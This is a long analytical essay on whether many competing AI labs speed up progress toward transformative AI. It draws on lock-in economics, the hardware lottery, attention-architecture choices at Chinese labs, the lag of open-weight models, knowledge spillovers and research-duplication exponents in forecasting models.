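A wins here only because 80 of the first 139 adopters happened to be R-types. Before anyone has chosen, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 10 adopters raises A's chance to 74%, so an early push from a single large backer could matter a lot. Lock-in takes 441 adopters on average. If each adopter added 0.2 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would be enough for lock-in, which would take an average of only 121 adopters.

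Luck decides the winner only when tastes are closely balanced. If 55% of arrivals were R-types instead of 50%, A would win 98.5% of the time. One technology comes to dominate only if returns rise with adoption. If adoption didn't change the payoffs, people would keep following their tastes and the two technologies would share the market about equally. The same would happen if adoption made a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out.

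The table also shows why the weaker technology is easier to help early. When A reaches its decisive lead, an S-type gives up only 0.1 by choosing B, so a small subsidy would be enough to reopen the contest. After a hundred more adopters, the S-type gives up 10.1.

### When the worse technology wins

Neither technology in that example is better for everybody. In another version, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to each new adopter, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth only 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. Everyone chooses A, starting with the first person. Once A has 90 adopters it is worth 19 to the next one, whereas B would have been worth 31 with the same number. Each person made a sensible choice, but they ended up with the worse technology.

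The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that an owner of B would have a reason to prevent this, and could do so by paying people to adopt B early and charging them more later. On these numbers, an owner who acted at once would spend 63 in total to win over the first 20 adopters, after which B would attract people without help. An owner who waited until A had 90 adopters would spend 382.5, spread over 50 people. Puffert replies that this works only if the owner knows in advance how good B will become, and that in the interesting cases, usually nobody knows. The backers of a neolab are in the position of B's owner, but they have no reliable table of payoffs.

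Real examples are also less clear than the model. The most famous is the QWERTY keyboard, which became standard partly because typing schools taught it and offices then bought the machines their typists knew. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. QWERTY is therefore better evidence that a standard can persist than that its persistence does much harm. Arthur's own example is the petrol car, which pulled ahead of steam between 1896 and 1898 when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. This makes steam a plausible competitor, but it doesn't prove that petrol was the worse choice.

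AI labs also have choices that Arthur's adopters lack. They can wait, change their minds, or use parts of both technologies in one system.

### Chips and software built for the leader

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be much better at this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

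This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back a sound idea for decades, but it can't show how often that happens. Neural networks are a well-known example because they eventually succeeded, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say how an idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design, may be a more recent case. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, so it was hard to find out whether they would work at a large scale.

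Chips have since become even more specialized for the transformer. The transformer's central operation, *attention*, compares each piece of text with earlier pieces and turns the scores into weights using a function called softmax. Softmax needs exponentials, which a slower part of the chip calculates while the fast matrix units sit idle. NVIDIA doubled the speed of that slower part in its Blackwell Ultra chip, which the company says makes attention up to twice as fast. A design without softmax would gain little from the change.

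The start-up Etched went much further in 2024, when it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. It could not run AlphaFold 2, for example, which predicts the structures of proteins. But when Etched (2026) presented its working systems in June, they could also run Mamba, the best-known of the *state-space models*, which compress earlier text into a running summary. In August, Etched (2026) said the systems were already running "non-transformer designs". NVIDIA isn't relying entirely on transformers either. Its Nemotron 3 Super model includes Mamba layers, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekaların tercih edeceği yapay zeka*.

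The hardware lottery therefore seems to have become milder for designs that are fairly close to transformers, but existing chips still influence which alternatives survive. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses LatentMoE, a technique that NVIDIA designed around the way GPUs work, as LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* explains. Existing chips pose little obstacle to a world model that trains on ordinary GPUs, but they might pose a much larger one to a method that replaced gradient descent altogether.

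### Benchmarks, revenue and training

Benchmarks could favour the leading approach because researchers choose tests on which it can make measurable progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared tests and tools create momentum and narrow the range of approaches researchers explore, but it doesn't measure the effect.

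An episode at the Chinese lab MiniMax suggests that an established approach can also benefit when benchmarks overrate an alternative. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that the lab replaced most of its models' attention with a kind that needs less computation and saw no problem on its usual benchmarks. Larger models then proved worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax found a way to correct this in small experiments, but worried that its tests might have missed other weaknesses. It went back to conventional attention, whose weaknesses people already knew from years of use.

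Revenue more obviously helps one approach dominate. Hooker describes several attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to build chips for neural networks, which failed partly because they had too few customers. GPUs later had enough customers because people bought them to play video games. Today, revenue from chatbots and coding tools helps pay for the next language model, while most neolabs still depend on investors.

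Researchers also tend to work with what they have learned. Until the mid-1990s, AI students generally had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited systems based on logical rules. Hooker reports that neural networks were cumbersome to write in either language, so most people working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Evidence from today is mostly anecdotal. Specialists can also help an approach that challenges the dominant one. MiniMax adopted its form of attention, which needs less computation, after its founder, Yan Junjie, spoke with Zhong Yiran, a researcher who had worked on it since 2021 and was looking for a company willing to try it at full scale.

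### Transformers and their rivals

A standard transformer compares each new piece of text with everything before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. A state-space model only updates its summary, so the work doubles. *Linear attention*, the kind Zhong worked on, does something similar. But a summary loses detail. 李 compares it to notes on a book, which may record the main ideas but not the exact words on page 37. *Sparse attention* is another compromise. It keeps a fuller record but uses only the parts that seem relevant.

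MiniMax has tried nearly all of these. Zhong recalled being almost 99% sure that linear attention would work at full scale, but guessed that Yan would have put the chance at about 50%. The project would take up more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. A model with 15 billion parameters that used only linear attention performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble finding specific details in long texts. MiniMax therefore added one layer of full attention for every seven linear layers. It did about 3,700 trial training runs before training the final model, MiniMax-01, which had 456 billion parameters.

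The lab then returned to full attention, but only briefly. AI agents build up long histories of searches, code and error messages, and full attention needed more and more computation to handle them. In June 2026 MiniMax switched to sparse attention. According to the company, when processing a million tokens (pieces of text), its new model needed about a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation.

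Other Chinese labs were mixing the same ingredients:

| Model | Released | How it handles earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Seven linear layers to one of full attention |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Full attention |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Linear layers with some compressed full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Three linear layers to one sparse |
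| GLM-5.3-Flash | By September 2026 | 34 linear layers and 11 sparse |

Linear attention was once outside the mainstream, but Kimi K3, which uses it, ranked just behind the best American models in tests by Artificial Analysis when it came out. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an experimental model from the year before. Kimi Linear had 48 billion parameters and K3 has 2.8 trillion. LeMagIT explains that K3's linear attention uses a running summary, as models like Mamba do, but keeps the transformer's way of matching queries to stored information.

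Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, likewise found compressed, sparse and linear methods in use among the leading open-weight models. It is unclear whether the closed American models have changed in the same way, because their developers publish little about how the models work.

Diffusion language models have made less progress. They start with scrambled or missing text and refine many words at once, whereas most language models write one token after another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that hardware optimised for transformers could cause researchers to neglect text diffusion, even if it might be better in the long run. In 2025, Google demonstrated an experimental Gemini model that used diffusion, but models that write one token at a time still dominate. The hardware explanation is only partly convincing, because many diffusion language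 models are transformers too. Software may be a bigger obstacle, since much of it assumes that a model writes in order.

Competition between transformers and state-space models led more to hybrids than to a clear winner. Several leading open models no longer use full attention in most of their layers, but hardly any leading model has abandoned attention completely. These hybrids are still language models, so they don't count as a separate bet in the portfolio argument.

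### Formal proof and ordinary language in mathematics

AI researchers have also disagreed about how a machine should do mathematics. One approach is to search for proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer can check every step. This gives the system a completely reliable signal to learn from, but it has relatively few formal proofs to train on, and somebody must first translate the problem into that language. The other approach is to reason in ordinary language, which offers far more training data but no automatic way to catch mistakes.

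Formal search was ahead in 2024. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, far longer than the students had.

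A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Formal systems had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle solved five problems in Lean, partly by planning its proofs in ordinary language first. AlphaProof had also relied on a language model, so the formal and ordinary-language approaches were never entirely separate.

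By autumn 2026 the leading labs were using ordinary-language reasoning and formal checking together. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had the proof in Lean the next day, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by the day after its release.

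Arthur's model helps explain why ordinary-language reasoning caught up so quickly. General models were improving for many other reasons, and customers with no interest in olympiad problems were helping to pay for the work. The specialised provers had much less such support. But their early lead at the olympiad didn't lock anyone in, and mathematicians didn't have to give up formal checking when another method became better at finding proofs.

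### Did competition find the best approach?

Language models built on transformers may dominate because competing labs tested the alternatives and found them worse. Another possible explanation is that labs stopped looking too early because the first good approach attracted all the support.

Seol (2026) takes the second view in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that GPUs made the transformer convenient and that researchers then mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. The brain, by contrast, uses differently structured regions for different tasks. Older image-recognition networks were also more specialised, built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and Seol points out that they needed far less data. But that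 advantage matters less when data is plentiful, and the brain's design isn't necessarily the best one for a computer.

MiniMax provides some of the best evidence for the first view. It had a strong financial reason to replace full attention and spent heavily on trying, but still went back to it. Within about a year, it changed course again because its models were doing different work. The best design depended on what people wanted to use it for, so the labs kept looking for better ones.

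Goldfeder and colleagues argue more broadly that sameness slows research. They propose replacing the goal of a single general system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task. They think the focus on language models has left researchers at a *local optimum*, a solution that is better than similar ones but may be worse than very different ones. One of the paper's authors is Yann LeCun, whose company, AMI Labs, would benefit if more people agreed.

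Their main example of a flaw in language models is that errors build up. If a model has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps is

$$P(\text{no mistake}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A correct proof with millions of lines should therefore be out of reach if mistakes are independent and the model can never correct them. But a model that can run its proof through Lean can find out which steps are wrong and try again. The results of 2026 suggest that compounding errors are a serious problem for a model working without feedback, but not a fundamental barrier to long tasks.

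The pace of progress is another reason to doubt that homogeneity has killed research. Baciak and colleagues cite an index of AI capabilities on which the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Transformers were already dominant when this acceleration began, so a homogeneous field can evidently move fast. Homogeneity may still have slowed research, but nobody can observe how quickly a more varied field would have progressed, and Goldfeder and colleagues offer no estimate.

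The evidence suggests that competition determined which components language models use. Labs seriously tested less compute-intensive forms of attention at full scale and adopted them where they helped. The success of language models shows that the overall approach works well, but not that it is better than the alternatives. World models and systems that learn from very little data have never had comparable resources, so their weaker results could reflect either a worse approach or less investment.

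### What a challenger needs

In Arthur's model, a newcomer that is only as good as the leader was at the start will fail, because the leader has improved since. If the leader has gained 9 points from its first 90 adopters, a newcomer that improves at the same rate must begin 9 points better than the leader did or find someone to make up the difference. A newcomer can most easily gain such an advantage in work for which the leader is becoming too expensive. For sparse and linear attention, that work was processing the long histories that agents produce.

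A rival technique also has a better chance if it doesn't need a new chip. Hooker put the cost of developing one at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years. Etched took nearly three years and had raised $800 million by the time it announced a working chip, although that money also paid for a factory and a data centre. Moonshot needed only new software for existing hardware. When it published Kimi K3, it also released the programs that run its form of attention efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), which makes the technique easier for other labs to adopt. Most of the layers in Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash already use Moonshot's linear attention, so the rival design is beginning to benefit from the increasing returns that protected the old one.

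Convincing other labs usually requires large-scale results, which are expensive. Linear attention seemed to work without full attention in MiniMax's 15-billion-parameter model, but larger models showed that it didn't. Developers of a rival approach therefore need backers who will pay for several rounds of tests, even when the first results are ambiguous.

Linear attention was also easier to adopt because a lab could use it in some layers of a transformer and keep the rest. A world model, or a system that learns without gradient descent, is harder to introduce this way. It may first need a market of its own, such as robotics, where it can earn money and improve while language models remain better at most other things. Electric cars, like steam cars, lost to petrol cars, but they came back about a century later, partly because sales of laptops and phones had funded better batteries.

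## Separate efforts or one shared research programme

When Z.ai built most of the layers in GLM-5.3-Flash from Moonshot's linear attention, it benefited from a bet that another company had paid for. In a financial portfolio, a share that does well does nothing to improve the others, but an AI lab that makes progress usually helps its rivals, whether it wants to or not. Economists call such help a spillover.

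If one success is enough, the portfolio argument doesn't depend on whether other labs can copy a finished transformative system, but it depends heavily on whether they can copy the breakthroughs that lead to one. Suppose transformative AI needs five breakthroughs, and each of ten labs has an even chance of making any given one of them by some date. A lab that learns nothing from the others has a 3.1% chance of making all five, and the chance that at least one of the ten labs does so is 27%. If every breakthrough reaches every lab, only one lab needs to make each breakthrough, and the chance of getting all five rises to 99.5%.

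This example is optimistic because it treats the labs' attempts as independent and the sharing as instant and free. But it shows that the formula for independent efforts can underestimate a field's chance of success when its members learn from each other. The formula overestimates that chance when they all depend on the same approach.

### How knowledge leaves a lab

Published papers are the most familiar channel. The transformer spread this way after Google researchers described it in 2017. Ideas also spread from poorer labs to richer ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with little compute can compete, cites DeepSeek's methods as examples of good research by such a lab and notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature.

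Open weights reveal more than a paper does, because a rival can run the model, study its design and train it further. Most people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 cannot run it, but a competing lab can. The model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested configuration for serving it uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Staff know things that aren't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and which details matter at a large scale. They spread this knowledge when they talk with friends at other companies and when they change employers, which they often do. Some move from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral in France, while others move from universities or small labs to the leading companies, so the leaders also gain knowledge this way.

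A lab can also train its model on text written by a rival's model, which developers loosely call *distillation*. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for a lab with little compute to keep up, and guesses that it can cut the compute needed to match a leader's broad abilities severalfold. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%.

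Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. That could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used. But a follower probably still has to do a lot of its own training before its model can reason well about many kinds of task, and a leader can keep its best model to itself.

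Finally, just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted seriously once somebody had done it. When Google DeepMind announced its protein model AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the outline of the design. A small academic team nevertheless built a similar system within seven months. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Knowing that the problem could be solved, and roughly how, evidently saved the team much of the search.

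### From o1 to general use

Reasoning models spread through several of these channels. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it largely by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company showed that the model's accuracy improved with more of this training and when it spent longer reasoning, but kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

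| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | Preview of a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model | 69 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | 141 |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI's Grok-3 mini | 160 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 329 |

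The dates from o3-mini onwards come from Epoch AI's list of models. DeepSeek and Moonshot announced their models on the same day. Both had found that they could train a reasoning model with a fairly simple recipe, giving it many problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so anyone could study a working reasoning model. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. By August 2025, reasoning was part of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model.

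These dates may be a poor measure of how long it takes to copy an idea. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than 130 days. But Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement, five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, Anthropic spent very little of the delay working out what OpenAI had done, and most of it training, testing and preparing a product.

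### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out, which was the time since o1-preview's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on its release in November 2026 to 93 days by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

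Other measurements vary with the kind of test. The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*), and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
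| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Cyber abilities, July 2026 (The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber abilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

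The gap is wider on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some open models may therefore do well on public tests partly because their developers prepared them for those tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that, ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate therefore looks too long for AI in general, but Epoch AI's October figure for cyber abilities is still within his range.

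It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. With the current lag of 4.4 months, those rates would put open models ahead in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, since copying can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a less steady pattern, in which closed models repeatedly pull ahead and open ones catch up. DeepSeek V3 drew almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release, but by then o1 had already opened a new gap.

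The leading closed labs are closer to each other. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 16 April 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 56 days earlier. Anthropic had passed Muse Spark's score 62 days before Meta released that model on 8 April. The scores are uncertain by at least three points, so both lags are rough. The order also changes often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini 3.1 Pro after two weeks.

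### What losing the leading lab would cost

If the leading lab closed and nothing else changed, the best available AI would be the runner-up's, perhaps about two months behind. But the runner-up may keep up partly because it can copy the leader.

Suppose the leader would have reached some milestone in 24 months. A lab that is two months behind would need 26 months at its present pace. If losing the leader slows its progress by 10%, it needs 26/0.9 = 28.9 months, so the milestone arrives nearly five months later. The table repeats this calculation for other lags. Its second and third rows show what would happen if every closed lab disappeared, leaving only open-weight developers.

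| Best remaining developer | Present lag | Delay at the same pace | Delay at a 10% slower pace | Delay at a 20% slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading closed lab | 2 months | 2 months | 4.9 months | 8.5 months |
| Open-weight labs, by general tests | 4 months | 4 months | 7.1 months | 11 months |
| Open-weight labs, by cyber tests | 7 months | 7 months | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |

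Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. It might be small, because rivals would probably hire the leader's staff and take over its chips, or large if the leader had an essential idea that nobody else could reconstruct. The lags are also measured only between public models, so a lab with a much stronger private model could be further ahead than they indicate. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may soon gain a larger advantage by running more copies of their best AI on their own research. For now, though, losing any one lab would probably delay progress by months, which the simple portfolio argument doesn't account for when another lab is sure to succeed.

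The labs remain unequal despite spillovers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a gap of that size, partly because even a lab that knew a rival's methods on release day might need three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could have learned everything they needed from rivals' results, they could have skipped most of those experiments.

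### Finding the same thing twice

R1 and Kimi k1.5 were responses to the same earlier model, so it is not very surprising that they appeared together. But even researchers who know nothing about each other's work often reach the same result. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would also have had several if other researchers had not stopped their work after reading about the result.

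The list leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it can't show directly how common duplication is, but a simple model of chance can give a rough estimate. Suppose attempts are spread at random across possible discoveries, so that the number of people who make each one follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of random events. If an average of *m* people make each possible discovery, there should be *m*/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles then imply an *m* of about 0.85.

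| | Average of 0.85 discoverers | Twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Possible discoveries that somebody makes | 57% | 82% |
| Of those, share made more than once | 37% | 62% |

In this model, doubling the effort produces only 1.4 times as many discoveries. The fit isn't perfect, since the model predicts about 11 quadruple discoveries and Merton found 17. Researchers probably crowd around the most promising ideas, which would make duplication more common than chance alone would. Duplicate work isn't all wasted, because a second result helps confirm the first, and a second team is insurance against the first one failing.

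### Dead ends that nobody reports

A lab that repeats a rival's failure usually ends up with nothing useful, unlike one that repeats a success, and it has little chance of finding out about the failure beforehand.

Akcigit and Liu model this problem with two firms and two projects. Both firms start on a risky project, which may be valuable or a dead end. The other project is safe, worth less but certain to pay off eventually. Everyone can see a success, but a firm's failures and changes of plan are private. A firm that hits a dead end switches to the safe project without telling its rival, which keeps working on something that cannot succeed. The firm prefers secrecy as long as the safe project has any value at all, because reporting the failure would bring the rival over to compete for it. It would have no reason to hide the failure if the safe project were worthless.

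Secrecy can also make a firm give up too soon. Suppose the risky project has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, while the safe one is worth 40. The risky project is the better choice at first, with an expected value of 60. Suppose also that if the project were good, the rival would have had a 60% chance of announcing a success by now. If the rival has announced nothing, the chance that the project is good falls to

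$$\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.6\times0.4+0.4}=37.5\%$$

Its expected value is now 37.5, less than 40. If we ignore the race between the firms, switching makes sense, even though the rival may just need more time. Akcigit and Liu find that the less productive firm is the one that gives up early, and that neither would give up early if they shared their results. A small AI lab might likewise abandon a good idea because a much larger one had apparently tried it and said nothing.

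Mathematicians have worked both openly and in secret. In the Polymath Project, 27 mathematicians worked on a problem in public and solved a more general version in 37 days. They posted more than 800 comments, many about ideas that failed. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months to hide what he was doing. These were different problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much time openness saves.

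Akcigit and Liu suggest that an outside body could collect regular payments from competing firms and reward those that report dead ends. AI labs sometimes report dead ends without being paid. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described two methods that had not worked well, one that scored each step of the model's reasoning and one that searched through possible answers the way a chess program searches through moves. A lab that read the paper could avoid some wasted work, or at least start with a better idea of what had gone wrong.

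### The duplication exponent

Economists summarise duplication with a single number, λ (lambda). If *R* is the amount of research under way, the pace of progress is proportional to *R* raised to the power λ:

$$\text{pace}\propto R^{\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 there is no waste, and ten times the research makes progress ten times as fast. At λ = 0.5, ten times the research makes progress only √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. The exponent doesn't depend on whether the extra research happens in new companies or existing ones. New companies may duplicate more work because they keep secrets from each other, or less because their leaders have different ideas.

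*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, for research in general, 100 times the effort over a year is equivalent to about 30 times the speed, which implies a λ of ln 30/ln 100, or 0.74. It describes this estimate as conservative. It also cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession. Copies of an AI model would not decline in ability as their number grew, so their λ should be closer to 1. If half of the gap between 0.74 and 1 disappeared, λ would be 0.87. New labs that have to hire less able people would not get this benefit.

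METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, forecasts the automation of AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model of AI research, the exponents for labour and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, so doubling both would make research 1.7 to 2 times as fast. Labour's exponent is only 12% to 35% of that sum, so doubling the staff without adding compute would speed up research by only 7% to 27%. METR describes these values as educated guesses.

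| λ | Pace with twice the research | Pace with ten times the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.74 | 1.7 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.87 | 1.8 times | 7.4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

Better estimates are hard to obtain because duplication is not the only reason that research slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard growth equation that separates two of the reasons:

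$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Tadepalli points out that historical data cannot identify λ separately from the other exponents. Researchers can use the data to estimate roughly the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. This ratio matters for a different question, whether AI that does its own research would keep accelerating. That would require an *r* above 1.

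Estimates of *r* span wide ranges. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and Tadepalli's estimate for the efficiency of AI software is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Even if we knew *r* exactly, we would not know how much labs duplicate each other's work. An *r* of 1.2 could mean a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42, so that doubling research makes progress 1.4 times as fast, or a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, so that doubling research makes progress twice as fast.

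The data have another weakness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software improved while compute was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent returns to research may be returns to compute. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. A lab founded with plenty of researchers but few chips might therefore add less than these estimates imply.

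The exponent also helps estimate how much progress would slow if the leading lab disappeared. If five equal labs become four and nobody takes over the lost resources, research falls to 80% of its former level. The pace of progress then falls by 11% at λ = 0.5, by 15% at 0.74 and by 20% at 1, close to the slowdowns assumed earlier.

### How forecasts count developers

A forecast can give each developer its own chance of success, add all their research together, or track only the leader. This choice largely determines whether adding more developers changes the forecast.

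None of the best-known forecasting models multiplies together the chances that individual companies will fail. The most similar arithmetic is in a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, which treats the search for artificial general intelligence as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success and lowers its estimate of that chance as failures accumulate. In one version each trial is a calendar year, so additional labs make no difference. In others each trial is a certain percentage increase in total research or compute, so new labs matter only if they add to the total.

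Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, pools research explicitly. The growth rate of software efficiency, *S*, depends on total spending on software research, *I*:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\theta S^{-\phi}I^{\lambda}$$

where θ and φ are constants. A single imaginary planner decides how much the world invests. Dividing the same spending among ten labs instead of five has no effect, and Epoch AI left other market structures to later work. The model's measure of capability depends on the largest training run, which receives all the compute that the planner sets aside for training. Real companies each train their own models, so GATE may overstate how good the best one would be.

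Davidson's later takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence with 2020 methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that this model and GATE both combine research inputs and convert them into better software with a growth equation. Both therefore belong with the models that pool research.

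The AI Futures Project's model follows one "AGI project" and estimates how quickly AI will automate its coding and then its choice of experiments. To account for duplicated work within the project, the model counts coders working in parallel only as the square root of their number, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. Adding rivals would change the result only if they affected the project's staff, chips or ideas. Other labs still affect the forecast indirectly, because it starts from METR's trend in the length of tasks that the best models can complete, and those models come from several companies that learn from each other. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same group, also focuses on one fictional leader, OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind.

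| What the forecast counts | Closest examples | If five equal labs become ten |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chances | Davidson's trials, though these are not companies | The chance of at least one success rises from 41% to 65%, if each lab has a 10% chance |
| Total research | *GATE* and Davidson's takeoff model | Progress is 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5, if research doubles |
| The leading lab | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and *AI 2027* | No change |

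A pace 1.4 times as fast shortens a ten-year wait to 7.1 years if research would otherwise have stayed constant. This follows from Tadepalli's equation for any β, as long as AI doesn't speed up its own development. But AI research has been growing very fast. If it were already going to double every year, doubling it today would put the industry about a year ahead, shortening the ten-year wait to 9.0 years at λ = 0.5. More labs bring transformative AI much closer only if they keep adding to the growth of research, or do something that the existing labs would not have done later anyway.

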